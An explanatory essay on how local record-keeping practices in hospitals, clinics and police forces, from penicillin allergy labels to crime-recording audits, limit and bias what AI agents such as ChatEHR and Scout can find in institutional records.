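# How local record-keeping shapes what AI agents can see

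## What does an AI agent read when it reads an institution's records?

Hospitals, police forces, councils and companies keep records of their cases and their work. A record here is anything the institution stores about them, including form fields, free-text notes, codes, support tickets, messages and transcripts of calls. Until recently only people read these records, most often colleagues of whoever wrote them. Now AI agents read them too. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that calls software tools to search records, reads the results and sometimes acts on them. One agent might go through a company's customer database before a sales call, and another might go through an issue tracker, the running list of bugs and requests that programmers keep.

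An AI agent never meets the patient or customer, so it can read only what somebody wrote down, and only if its tools look in the right place. What people write down varies between sites. A site is any unit with its own way of keeping records, such as a hospital, ward, police force, council team, company or software repository. A site's recording practice is its habits about what staff write down, who does it, when, where and in what form. Staff seldom describe these habits to outsiders, and many could not if asked.

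Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have used data from electronic health records (EHRs), the software and databases that hold a health provider's patient information, for decades. Medicine is also where agents of this kind are easiest to observe in daily use.

### ChatEHR and Scout

In January 2024 Stanford Medicine, in California, gave its staff a secure web application for language models. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that users had to copy and paste chart text into it, which discouraged them from using it for long histories. Stanford's engineers then built ChatEHR, which opens as a tab inside the electronic health record (EHR) and gives the model the chart.

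Getting the chart to the model took several attempts. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), the engineers first used a reporting database that updated only once a night, then tried to combine it with live messages but found the two hard to reconcile. They settled on FHIR, a vendor-neutral standard for exchanging health data. A clinician who opens the tab now picks data sources and a time range. The software fetches the matching data, reformats it for a language model and puts it in the model's context window, the text the model can take in at once. A patient's timeline can run to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). When it exceeds the window, the software splits it into chunks, sends them to several model calls in parallel and combines the answers.

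In the first three months after ChatEHR's full launch in September 2025, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. By July 2026, Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page listed more than 3,400 active users and more than 150,000 sessions. About 60% of the use now goes through programming interfaces rather than the chat window. That includes seven automations, each a fixed prompt that runs over a defined set of patients. They screen patients for transfer to another care setting, identify surgical patients who may also need a hospital physician, look for surgical site infections, sort referrals at the contact centre, sort orthopaedic referrals, find patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care, and check billing accounts. The hospice automation searches 600 charts to find 10 to 40 candidates. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes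 how a model in the infection automation reads clinical notes and flags patients for quality specialists to review. The model can't flag an infection that the notes don't mention.

ChatEHR's chat window is a borderline case of an agent, because the user and the surrounding software choose what the model reads. Scout, at Duke Health in North Carolina, is clearly an agent. Its orchestrator, a language model, takes the user's question, makes a plan and calls other models as tools, such as one that finds the relevant notes and another that filters laboratory values. Each claim in the answer links to its source passage.

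Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested whether this saves time. Senior physicians in seven specialties each wrote a realistic task and picked ten charts of patients they knew. Twenty participants, none of whom knew the patients, each worked through the ten charts in their specialty, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order, for a total of 200 cases. The geometric mean time per case was 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 with Scout, a saving of 37.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 31% to 44%). The physicians then scored the results without knowing which ones had involved Scout. Accuracy and relevance were no worse with Scout, within a margin set beforehand, and completeness was 0.84 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10. In a separate pilot in late 2025, 213 users sent Scout 6,641 queries.

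*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 1,028 people used over five months at a European university hospital. In September 2026, OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*).

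### One penicillin reaction on its way to the model

Suppose a six-year-old gets a rash after three days of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Forty years later, the same person is in hospital with an infection, and a doctor asks an AI agent whether penicillin is safe for them.

An event has to happen before anyone can record it. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) traced the chain from clinical event to reused data and found 13 places where bias can enter. It began with this seemingly trivial condition, using blood pressure as an example. Incentives in the United Kingdom led family doctors to measure it in almost everyone, while Dutch incentives covered patients with chronic disease, so a healthy Dutch adult may have no reading. Similarly, a patient who was never sent for an allergy test has no test result to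 find.

Somebody then has to notice the rash and interpret it, and a parent may blame the drug for a rash that came with a virus. According to the review *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, most penicillin allergy entries go back to vague childhood events, such as a rash, an upset stomach or a relative's report, that were never formally evaluated but stay in the EHR for decades. Records therefore omit some real reactions and list some harmless episodes as allergies.

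Next, a member of staff has to decide that the matter deserves an entry, and competent staff often have sound reasons to leave things out. Omissions are hard to count for allergies, because an allergy that nobody wrote down leaves no trace, but easier to count where a device has recorded the fact anyway. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* examined patients with at least two high blood-pressure readings a month or more apart and found no matching diagnosis in the history or problem list for 39.8% of them. Some of their doctors may have judged the readings a false alarm, but an agent that searched only the diagnosis list could not tell that judgment from an oversight.

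What an agent finds also depends on which system holds the entry. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) compared primary care and hospital allergy records for the same people in Madrid. Of 223 patients with a drug allergy on record, 94 had it only in the hospital system and 36 only in primary care. Another 88 had entries in both, though for 12 of these the two systems listed entirely different drugs. The other five had the allergy recorded only in free-text notes. The sample leans towards the hospital, whose allergy department had written most of its entries, so the exact split will not hold elsewhere. One patient went into anaphylactic shock after staff gave amoxicillin, because the known allergy was missing from the electronic record and no alert fired.

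Software changes add to the confusion. A family doctor quoted in *What are patients' and healthcare professionals' views on managing penicillin allergy* remembered recording allergies first at the top of a green paper chart, then in electronic memos, and finally in a dedicated field, with the older entries now mixed up among the three.

What the agent sees then depends on its tool. In Madrid, a tool that could query only the hospital's allergy list would have found nothing for 41 of the 223 patients, and one that could query only the primary care list would have found nothing for 99. Some tools also limit how far back they look. An early Stanford pilot, which summarised patients' histories for an ear, nose and throat clinic, drew on one year of notes, but our patient had the rash forty years ago. Only a third of ChatEHR sessions load every available type of data. Scout's orchestrator can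 fetch allergy information, but only if it decides that the question calls for it.

Last, the model reads the text that has reached it, which may be a single word. Free-text allergy entries often consist of "rash", "reaction" or "unknown". According to *High-Risk Penicillin Reaction Flags in the Medical Record*, even fuller descriptions in the EHR's allergy module are incomplete and mix up intolerance with allergy, but clinicians frequently rely on them. ChatEHR's standing instructions tell the model to answer only from the notes supplied and not to fill gaps with assumptions. This guards against invention, but it also means the model won't fill in information lost at earlier stages. Models also make their own mistakes at this stage. When Gao and colleagues checked a sample of Scout's output by hand, one kind of error they found was using old information that a more recent note contradicted.

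### Same patients, different charts

A little notation makes the problem precise. Let W be the facts (whether the patient is truly allergic) and R the record. The recording practice of site s is P_s(R|W), the probability of a given record when the facts are W. An agent has to reason the other way, from the record to the facts, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P_s(W|R) ∝ P_s(R|W) × P_s(W)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by P_s(R), the share of charts at the site that contain this record, turns it into a probability. P_s(W) is the case mix, the actual mix of people or events the site deals with, however it records them. If R is what the tool returns rather than the whole chart, P_s(R|W) must also account for retrieval losses.

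These three invented sites have 100 patients each, and counts are rounded to whole patients. At A, staff question patients closely before they enter an allergy. At B, staff enter whatever the patient reports. C has more patients who are truly allergic, and its staff record allergies the way A's do.

| Site | Truly allergic | Correct allergy entries | Mistaken allergy entries | Chance that an entry is true |
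|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 9 in 11 (82%) |
| B | 10 | 9 | 18 | 9 in 27 (33%) |
| C | 28 | 25 | 2 | 25 in 27 (93%) |

A and B have the same case mix, yet an agent finds a penicillin entry in 11 charts at A and 27 at B. The input distribution, which is how often a system meets each kind of input, therefore differs between them. The meaning of the entry also differs, because identical wording is probably true at A and probably false at B.

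A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs engineers trained or tested a system on and the inputs it gets in use. Going from A to B is one, and so is going from A to C, but the shift to C comes from case mix and is easier to handle. Staff at A and C write entries under the same conditions, so an entry multiplies the odds of a true allergy by about 40 at both sites. An agent that has learned this weight at A needs only the new base rate at C. At B an entry multiplies the odds by 4.5, and correcting the base rate won't fix that. B and C each have 27 entries, so counting entries doesn't distinguish the two shifts. Detecting the shift from A to B requires comparing the entries with the facts.

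At real sites, differences in recording practice are hard to separate from differences among patients. In *Documenting Penicillin Allergy*, Shah, Ridgway and colleagues (2016) studied 232,616 patients of one Chicago health network in which every doctor used the same EHR software. Among family doctors and internists with large patient lists, the share of patients with a recorded allergy to beta-lactams (the penicillins and their relatives) ranged from 7.9% to 24.8%. This was much more variation than the researchers found when they simulated entries falling on patients at random, at the network's overall rate. Chance therefore doesn't explain the range, but differences among patients might, because older patients and women had more allergy entries and the lists may have differed in age or sex. Among patients with an allergy entry, the share whose chart described the reaction ranged from 5.4%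 to 51.9%, which is harder to attribute to the patients. Some descriptions are missing because patients didn't remember the reaction, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold range. Even so, the differences between lists don't only reflect how each doctor keeps records, since the patient's own doctor had written only 17.2% of the entries.

Doctors acted on these entries. Among patients who later received an antibiotic, 3.5% of those with an allergy entry got a penicillin first, compared with 21.9% of those without one. An agent's advice on prescriptions would also depend on who wrote the entries.

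### What one test score leaves out

Suppose developers test an agent at site A, and the agent treats every entry as true and every chart without one as clear. It is right about 97 patients in 100. At site B, the same agent is right about 81. The agent's score at site s is the sum of P_s(W) × P_s(R|W) over all combinations of facts W and record R for which its answer is correct. Recording practice, P_s(R|W), is part of every term, but a reader cannot recover it from the total alone. Nor can a reader infer site B's score from a published score of 97 for site A, and the average of 89 is wrong for both sites.

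If the graders take their answer key from the chart itself, an agent that copies out the allergy field would score 100 at A, B and C, and the test would show no differences in their record-keeping.

Published error rates for chart summaries measure faithfulness to the chart, so a summary that repeats a false penicillin label counts as free of error. Shah and colleagues had a language model compare 719 ChatEHR summaries with the patients' charts, and it found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements without support in the chart) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) per summary. The true rates may be lower, because when the Duke team tried a similar automated judge on Scout and checked five patients' output by hand, 11 of the 17 claims it had flagged were supported. Stanford's team pulls the records of some test patients again from time to time, partly to catch changes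 in how staff document, which is a sensible check on drift within one institution.

Scout's trial had a better standard for grading, since the graders were physicians who knew the patients. But every chart came from Duke, and both arms of the trial shared its recording practice, so the trial can't show how the 37.6% saving would change where staff write differently. For example, emergency departments often close a visit with a generic diagnosis such as "chest pain", and one task was to find a more specific diagnosis in the rest of the chart. How much an agent can help with that depends on how much else the staff wrote down. Gao and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other institutions or EHRs.

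Few medical agents have been tested even this much. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies and found that they relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective datasets and small expert panels. Researchers examined much less consistently whether results hold outside the setting that produced them.

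## Why do competent staff keep records that look incomplete?

Long before anyone built AI agents, a team of outside sociologists searched the records of the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, for facts that the staff had not written down. They wanted to know how the clinic chose which applicants to treat. They planned to follow applicants through intake, examination and treatment, count how many remained at each stage, and find the selection criteria in the clinic's folders. The clinic gave them access, and they expected closely supervised coders to extract what they needed.

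Garfinkel (2000), in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a chapter from 1967, describes how the plan failed. After a first trial, the team brought in coders with sociology degrees, allowed them to draw inferences and encouraged them to search hard. They still found answers to few of the planned questions. These are some of the results for 661 cases, in percent:

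| Item | Read directly | Inferred with confidence | Inferred with doubt | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Age | 91.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Occupation | 39.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 55.6 |
| Education | 35.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 60.7 |
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reason for turning an applicant away | 71.4 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 19.7 |
| Earlier psychiatric experience | 32.8 | 46.5 | 1.7 | 19.0 |
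| Motivation for therapy | 28.4 | 28.3 | 11.3 | 32.0 |

The team dropped other items altogether because the folders contained too little about them. These included income, birthplace, missed appointments and the type of treatment staff had recommended.

Skilled coders could fill some of the gaps by inference. They could infer an applicant's earlier psychiatric experience in nearly half the cases, presumably because other papers in the folder contained relevant information. For occupation, inference added only about five percentage points. The coders rated their own confidence, and the chapter reports no check of their inferences against the facts.

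Garfinkel came to regard the gaps as "normal, natural" difficulties, meaning that staff produced them by following the clinic's rules of good practice. Similar gaps turned up in clinic after clinic and survived attempts at reform. Records can still differ between sites even when staff leave things out for the same reasons, because what they leave out depends on how much time they have, what their colleagues already know and who might inspect the file.

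### The cost of an entry

The simplest reason is that complete records take time to keep. A member of staff can note a patient's age and sex almost at a glance and ask about an occupation in a moment, but a full work history takes much longer. Garfinkel reports that nearly every proposal to improve the clinic's records prompted the question of how much time the nurse would have to spend on it.

Garfinkel doubted that a clinic could solve the problem by paying for more clerks, because it can't know what future readers of its records will need. Managers can order staff to collect standard information for the archive, but staff are less motivated when nobody can yet tell them what it is for. When a researcher later brings a specific question, the standard items often don't cover it. An AI agent is one of these unforeseen readers, since much of what it reads was written before anyone planned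 to use one.

Ngin (1994), in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, observed nurses at three American university hospitals and held focus groups with them. When the nurses were busy, they looked after patients first and wrote the official paperwork at the end of the shift, from memory or from jottings.

In one of Ngin's examples, a nurse finds the frail Mrs Jones sitting in a chair. Mrs Jones wants to get into bed by herself, so the nurse stands behind her while she slowly does so. The nurse then notices that Mrs Jones has soiled herself, fetches a clean gown and towel, washes and changes her, turns up the heating and brings her a glass of water. All this takes 25 minutes. The progress notes will probably contain "Patient ambulated without assistance", meaning that she walked unaided.

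The entry is accurate and useful to the next shift, because it records how mobile Mrs Jones is. But an agent that estimated nursing workload from it would conclude that she had needed no help, and one that searched for signs of incontinence would find nothing. Software that drafts notes from recorded conversations reduces the work of writing notes, but there was little conversation during most of this episode.

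### What a colleague reads in four lines

Doctors also leave out what a colleague can infer. In *Documents and professional practice*, Heath and Luff (2000) studied the paper records that doctors in the United Kingdom preferred, to find out why these doctors refused to use an expensive new computer system. Their phrase "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records reverses Garfinkel's title.

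Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, summarises research on medical records from which colleagues could infer opinions that the doctors never spelled out. A typical entry had two or three lines, giving the patient's complaint, the diagnosis and the treatment, in that order. If a trivial treatment followed a serious complaint, or if the complaint was in quotation marks, a colleague could gather that the doctor had not believed it. If the entry listed a minor treatment and a referral to a social worker but no diagnosis, a colleague could infer that the doctor considered the patient mentally unstable.

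The new system's records were more complete but lacked this compact layout, and Rawls writes that this made them meaningless. That seems too strong, because a doctor can surely learn something from a diagnosis in a separate field. But software loses information when it keeps the words and not their arrangement. The same could happen when software such as ChatEHR's reformats a chart for a language model.

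A note from a Dutch cancer ward shows how much a few words can convey. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996) quotes it from the record of a patient called Mr Wood, who was in hospital with a recurrence of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The paper explains that the reinfusion was of his bone marrow cells, that the two abbreviations stand for antibiotics, and that the last line refers to a fever. Someone familiar with cancer care would probably add the rest of the middle column.

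| Words in the note | What a colleague reads | What an outsider may miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Now 8 days post-reinfusion" | Mr Wood got his bone marrow cells back eight days ago, after chemotherapy. He probably still has very few white blood cells, so an infection could kill him. | Why anyone is counting the days |
| "Last night started amica 2 x 700" | He is on an antibiotic, presumably amikacin, at 700 mg twice a day. The staff did not wait until morning. | The drug's full name, the unit and the urgency |
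| "ripera 4 x 4 gr." | He is also on a second antibiotic, presumably piperacillin. Using two together suggests that the staff are covering many possible bacteria. | That the two drugs are a response to one problem |
| "Origin?" | Nobody has yet found the cause of the fever, so the next bacterial cultures and X-rays matter. | That he has a fever at all |

The note does not contain the word "fever", so an agent that searched for that word, or for "infection" or "piperacillin", would not retrieve it. An agent that did retrieve the note would probably interpret it better than a lay reader, because language models have learned the relevant medicine from textbooks.

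Textbooks do not cover how this ward works. Its doctors may start both drugs whenever a transplant patient's temperature passes a fixed limit, in which case the prescription is little evidence of how ill Mr Wood looked. If they start them only for patients who look seriously ill, the same prescription is alarming. The staff have no reason to write down which practice they follow, because everyone who normally reads the note already knows.

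Garfinkel lists what clinic staff must know, and expect one another to know, to make sense of a folder: the people it refers to, the people who wrote in it, how the clinic currently runs, the history they share with patients and colleagues, and the clinic's procedures, including how to read a folder. Most of this knowledge is specific to the clinic, and it gives a colleague a working sense of P_s(R|W), the site's recording practice. An agent new to the site must either learn this or assume that the site resembles the ones in its training data.

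Individual entries also depend on the entries around them. According to Berg and Bowker, doctors on Mr Wood's ward opened most daily notes with a short summary that nobody could interpret without the rest of the record. *Cooperative Epistemic Work in Medical Practice*, by Bansler, Havn and colleagues, similarly describes doctors' notes as parts of one narrative that explains the course of an illness. A search tool that returns single passages separates them from that narrative.

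### Writing with an inquiry in mind

Staff also think about who might read the file if something goes wrong. Garfinkel distinguishes two ways of reading a clinic folder. An actuarial reader treats it like a record of loan repayments, from which anyone who has learned the rules gets the same balance. If the balance doesn't match the payments, something is missing. A contractual reader treats the folder as material for showing that the clinic and the patient each did what others could properly expect of them. "Contract" here means the understood terms on which a clinic treats people, signed or not.

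As actuarial records, the folders were so poor that the sociologists wondered why the staff took such trouble over them. The folders made more sense as material from which a clinician could later assemble a justification, much as a lawyer builds a case from scattered documents. Staff could not know in advance which material they would need. Repetitions and omissions also have to be read differently in such a file. If two notes contain the same statement, the second may merely repeat the first or may confirm it, and a reader can decide which only after settling what the file is supposed to establish.

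The figures only partly fit this account. Staff almost always recorded which clinician had held the intake interview and who the first therapist was (96.2% of cases), as one would expect if they might have to answer for what happened. But in half the cases the coders could not find out who had been in charge of the intake conference, which matters just as much for accountability. Names also take little effort to write, and that alone might explain why staff recorded them. Garfinkel does not test his interpretation of the folders against this simpler explanation.

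Nurses in Ngin's study said they wrote in the official medical record mainly to satisfy regulators and the law. Some knew of doctors who would deny giving a spoken order if the outcome was bad, so nurses in some units accepted only written orders. A signed order may therefore be in the chart because a nurse wanted protection.

Fear of blame can affect what staff write in a record as well as whether they write one. *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'* (Trace, 2002) reviews studies of record-keeping in law enforcement. In a scene recorded by the sociologist John Van Maanen, a sergeant read an officer's report and advised him to write that a kick to the face came before entry into the patrol wagon, because otherwise he would certainly face a brutality complaint. The officer rewrote the report twice before the sergeant was satisfied. According to another study that Trace discusses,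 parole officers sometimes created a record to threaten a parolee, to get rid of a troublesome one or to protect themselves from a supervisor.

In a 1969 study of a public welfare agency in the United States, Don Zimmerman followed caseworkers as they decided who qualified for assistance. They treated an applicant's own account as a claim to be checked, but generally accepted papers from other offices, such as birth certificates, as fact. They seldom asked how the other office had got its information. A file full of such papers made the decision defensible, even if one of the papers was wrong. An AI agent that reads "age verified" in such a file can infer only that someone saw a document.

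These habits also affect statistics compiled from the files. Sociologists had long complained that official crime figures were a poor measure of crime. John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel replied in 1963 that the figures measure how police, courts and other agencies define, classify and record people as offenders, and are therefore evidence about those agencies.

Albert Meehan's research on an American suburb, which Trace also discusses, shows how a town can come to have a low official rate of juvenile misbehaviour. Residents wanted to protect their children's reputations, so they pressed the police not to arrest them. The police turned to surveillance instead and noted what they saw on small cards for internal use. The cards were often detailed but cryptic, and readers needed to know how the police worked to understand them. An agent that read only arrest reports would conclude that the town's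 teenagers were unusually well behaved. Meehan found that towns with apparently equal levels of juvenile misbehaviour had very different official rates, though nobody has a neutral count of misbehaviour. The invented sites A and B are similar, since they had the same case mix but different records.

### Are records impartial by-products of work?

Archivists traditionally took a more trusting view of records. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson, whose manual appeared in 1922, gave the best-known version of this view in English. On this view, staff make records to get their work done, not to inform or persuade posterity, so the records are impartial evidence of that work. Trace points out that this impartiality concerns how a record came into being, not its content, so even on the traditional view an author could be mistaken or prejudiced.

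Trace argues that the view still fails, because staff write with readers and purposes in mind. They need not be lying. No report can describe an event completely, and people learn from their colleagues which parts to include. But the result can mislead a reader who looks for the usual signs of reliability. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard found that some police interview records written from memory looked more like a linguist's verbatim transcript than those taken down at the time. Officers who were composing speech paid more attention to its form and included interruptions and gestures. A language model that treats vivid detail as a sign of accuracy would rely on the wrong documents.

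The case against the archivists relies largely on evidence from the police and the courts, where staff expect hostile lawyers to read their records. A programmer who closes a bug report has less to fear, so the effect may be weaker in bug reports. Jenkinson's argument also holds in part, because the clinic staff who left out applicants' occupations had no idea that a sociologist would come and so were not trying to mislead one. Records are likely to be most impartial on questions that their writers did not foresee, and least impartial on questions that could be used to judge those writers.

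The same note can therefore deserve more trust from an agent on some questions than on others. A nurse's note may be good evidence of a patient's mobility and weaker evidence that the nurse checked on the patient every hour. Entries that leave no room for judgement, such as a machine's time stamps, come closest to the by-products that Jenkinson described, although a person may still have decided when to switch the machine on.

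### The notes that staff use themselves

If staff write the official file largely for inspectors and lawyers, they need something else to work from. Ngin found that hospital nurses relied on two kinds of document that rarely or never became part of the medical record. One was the Kardex, which they called "the bible". It was a folder with an index card for each patient. Nurses wrote on the cards in pencil and rubbed out whatever no longer applied. Besides treatments and standing orders, they noted whether a patient was hard of hearing, had trouble swallowing or tended to pull at a drip. They recorded details like these only in the Kardex, if they wrote them down at all.

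Each nurse also carried a worksheet through the shift. It held a checklist of tasks, along with vital signs and observations that the nurse later copied into the chart. At the end of the shift, the nurse gave a spoken report to the next one and threw the sheet away. Doctors and medical students used pocket cards in a similar way.

Most of the nurses' writing nevertheless went into the official documents. The more experienced nurses spent much of their time writing formal care plans, though they saw little use in them because they already knew what a given diagnosis called for. When they wanted to know what had happened to a patient in their absence, they asked a colleague first, partly because they could ask follow-up questions, and turned to the chart second. An agent that has only the chart therefore lacks the source these nurses often consulted first.

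Ngin's observations date from the early 1990s, when most nursing notes at these hospitals were still on paper. Other staff also keep second sets of records, and they did so in the 2000s too. In *Ghost Charts and Shadow Records*, Balka studied the duplicate charts that two outpatient clinics at a Canadian hospital, one for neurosurgery and one for digestive diseases, kept alongside the official files. The study included observations and interviews on 31 days in 2007 and 2008. A 2007 accreditation report had found such records in 11 clinical areas of one health authority in Nova Scotia.

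Clinic staff used these "ghost charts" to schedule procedures, coordinate appointments and answer patients who phoned unexpectedly. The charts duplicated some of the hospital record, such as laboratory results, but also held information recorded nowhere else, such as nurses' notes on what they had taught a patient. Each clinical group also prepared its own cover sheet with the facts that mattered to its specialty. Balka concludes that the hospital record served as an archive and the ghost chart as the working document. There were also anecdotal reports that staff elsewhere used separate charts to keep sensitive matters such as addiction or sexual assault out of general view.

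Because of these charts, a doctor elsewhere in the hospital may treat a patient without knowing what the clinic knows, and a patient who requests their records may receive only the official part. Staff therefore have legal reasons to keep quiet about the charts, which helps explain why researchers have published so little about them. For the same reason, a developer who asks a hospital where its records are may not hear about all of them.

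Balka adds that nobody would have expected the two clinics to share a single record if they had been separate institutions outside the hospital. Where an institution draws its boundaries partly determines whether a second chart counts as a breach of good practice or an ordinary file.

### Do required fields solve the problem?

Much of this evidence comes from paper records, and software may have made it obsolete. Several of the reasons for ghost charts were physical. A paper chart could not be in two clinics at once, the central records department took too long to deliver it, and test results arrived on paper that someone had to file. A shared EHR can remove all three problems. Designers can also make a field compulsory, so that nobody can save the form without filling it in.

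That deals with blanks, but Garfinkel's account of forms suggests that the answers may then be inaccurate. Suppose a form asks a yes-or-no question and the clinician knows that neither answer fits the patient. They could write a comment in the margin, but this happens with many questions and many patients, and nobody has time to comment on them all. So they pick an answer, distorting the case because they are trying to be helpful and follow the form.

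A form's printed terms also stay the same when policy, staffing or procedure changes, so staff may start using them to mean different things. Garfinkel found that even small procedural changes could make large parts of a form hopelessly ambiguous. An agent comparing entries from before and after such a change would see the same field label and no sign that its meaning had changed.

Forms also affect what happens to patients. Berg and Bowker describe the temperature sheet at the front of Mr Wood's record, which divides each day into eight-hour periods. Nurses take his temperature and pulse every eight hours, which gives the sheet its even curve and helps determine when he sleeps. When the curve peaks, doctors prescribe an antibiotic and then use the same curve to judge its effect. In this sense, they argue, the record helps to produce the patient and does not merely describe him. A regular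 series of measurements may therefore reflect the layout of a form rather than anyone's concern about the patient.

Similarly, they claim that the clinic exists for its managers partly as a set of records about who did what. In the hospitals Ngin studied, for example, nurses filled in a classification form that managers used for staffing and budgets. The form had no place for housekeeping, case conferences, calls to other departments or paperwork, although all of these took up nurses' time. A manager who planned from the forms would underestimate how much work there was.

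Making a field compulsory can make it more complete but less reliable. Suppose staff know how 60 of 100 patients reacted to penicillin, and record it correctly for 57 of them. While the field is optional, they leave it blank for the other 40. Once it is compulsory, they choose the most likely option for those 40 and are right for 20 of them. Completeness rises from 60% to 100%, but the share of entries that are correct falls from 95% to 77%.

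The site now has 20 more correct entries, which may be useful for some purposes. But an agent can no longer tell the 60 informed entries from the 40 guesses, as it could when staff left those 40 blank. An "unknown" option preserves the difference, as long as hurried staff don't also choose it for reactions they could have looked up.

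## How much do records differ between sites, and what happens to software moved between them?

Suppose one police force has 9,000 assaults on its crime system and a neighbouring force of the same size has 6,000. People in the first area may commit more assaults. Or each force may be told of 10,000 assaults, with the first recording nine in ten and the second six in ten. The counts fit either explanation, just as 27 allergy entries fitted both site B and site C in the invented example.

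To tell the explanations apart, researchers need information from outside the database. Auditors go back to a source closer to the event, such as a phone call reporting a crime, and check whether and how staff recorded it. Health researchers follow people who move house, because the patient stays the same while the doctors change. Others compare similar patients at different sites, hoping that any difference in the notes comes from the people who wrote them.

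### What callers told the police

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the police in England and Wales, began auditing crime records in 2014 out of concern about how performance targets were affecting them. Its report *How effectively do the police record crime?* (2025) explains the method. Each force hands over three months of records of crime-related incidents reported by phone or online. Inspectors draw a random sample, listen to the calls and read the related forms. They work out which crimes the force should have recorded under the national rules, then check whether it did. Between 2021 and 2025 they reviewed 19,414 records from all 43 forces.

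Here W is what the caller reported and R is the entry on the crime system, so the audit directly estimates P_s(R|W), the force's recording practice. These are the national results, as the percentage of reported crime that forces recorded:

| Audit | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| 2016–20 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 93.6 |
| 2021–22 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 96.2 |
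| 2023–25 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 95.9 |

In the 2021–25 audits, individual forces recorded between 86.4% and 98.1% of reported crime. If the public reported the same number of crimes to the forces at either end of that range, their recorded totals would differ by about 14%, which is tolerable for some purposes. But the force with the lower rate would have left out about seven times as many crimes, which is much worse for an agent checking whether a particular caller has been a victim before. The true spread is probably a little narrower. Inspectors reviewed about 450 records per force on average, so chance will have raised some forces' rates and lowered others', and they audited forces at different times while recording was improving nationally.

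A force's overall recording rate reveals little about which crimes it misses. Inspectors checked incidents closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person, and found that forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in them. Half of the missing crimes were harassment. An agent that searched the crime system for a history of harassment would therefore find far less of it than the 94.8% average suggests.

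Some of the missing crimes are in the system under another category. Forces should have recorded 1,892 rapes, but they failed to record 132 of them as rapes. They had entered 64 under N100, a code for reports of rape that nobody has confirmed, and 26 as a different crime. The other 42 had no crime record at all. An agent that counted recorded rapes would miss all 132, but it might find most of them by reading everything filed under the victims' names.

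Police forces also differ in how quickly they record crimes. The rules normally allow 24 hours. Five forces met this limit for more than 95% of crimes, and five met it for fewer than 40%. One of the slow forces recorded only 2.6% of crimes on time and took more than a week to record most of them. An agent that checked that force's records each morning for new crimes would find almost none. A test on last year's data would not reveal the problem, because the late entries would have been added by then.

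Changes in recording rules can look like changes in behaviour. Since May 2023, if a victim reports stalking, harassment or controlling behaviour together with another crime by the same person, the force should record only one crime, nearly always the stalking, harassment or controlling behaviour. This made the recording of violent crime appear to improve, so HMICFRS warns against comparing the later figures directly with the earlier ones, although it believes that much of the improvement is real. Inspectors also found that in just over half of the 301 such cases they examined in 16 forces, the force had recorded the other crime instead, so a stalking case may appear in the crime system only as criminal damage.

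Forces also over-record crimes. Of the 16,257 recorded crimes in the sample, 379 (2.3%) should not have been recorded, for example because they were duplicates or no crime had taken place. The share ranged from zero to 5% across forces. According to HMICFRS, over-recording was common in forces that were trying hard to improve, and staff sometimes recorded a crime just in case. The invented site B, where staff enter every allergy a patient mentions, is also prone to over-recording.

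### One force over five years

Greater Manchester Police shows how much recording practice can change within one site. These are the inspectorate's estimates of the share of reported crime it recorded:

| Reports examined | Share recorded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 inspection | 85.5% | ±1.9 |
| June to August 2017 | 89.1% | ±1.7 |
| April to June 2020 | 77.7% | ±3.2 |
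| May to July 2021 | 90.6% | ±2.8 |

The first two figures come from *Greater Manchester Police* (2016), by HMIC, and *Greater Manchester Police* (2018), by the same inspectorate under its present name, HMICFRS. HMICFRS's *Greater Manchester Police’s service to victims of crime* reported the fall, and its *Overall summary* of the next inspection reported the recovery. Both changes are much too large to be sampling error.

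Even if people had reported the same number of crimes in the 2020 and 2021 periods, the number on the system would have risen by about 17%. An agent asked about crime trends in Manchester could easily have described a crime wave. The force had tightened its oversight of recording, and the inspectors found that it was now sometimes recording more crimes than the rules required. This led to unnecessary investigations, which delayed the necessary ones.

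According to the Greater Manchester Combined Authority (2025), a central unit has recorded all crime since August 2024, a deliberate move away from recording by frontline officers. This should make entries more consistent across the force, but it also means that an agent tuned on officers' entries now reads entries written by different people.

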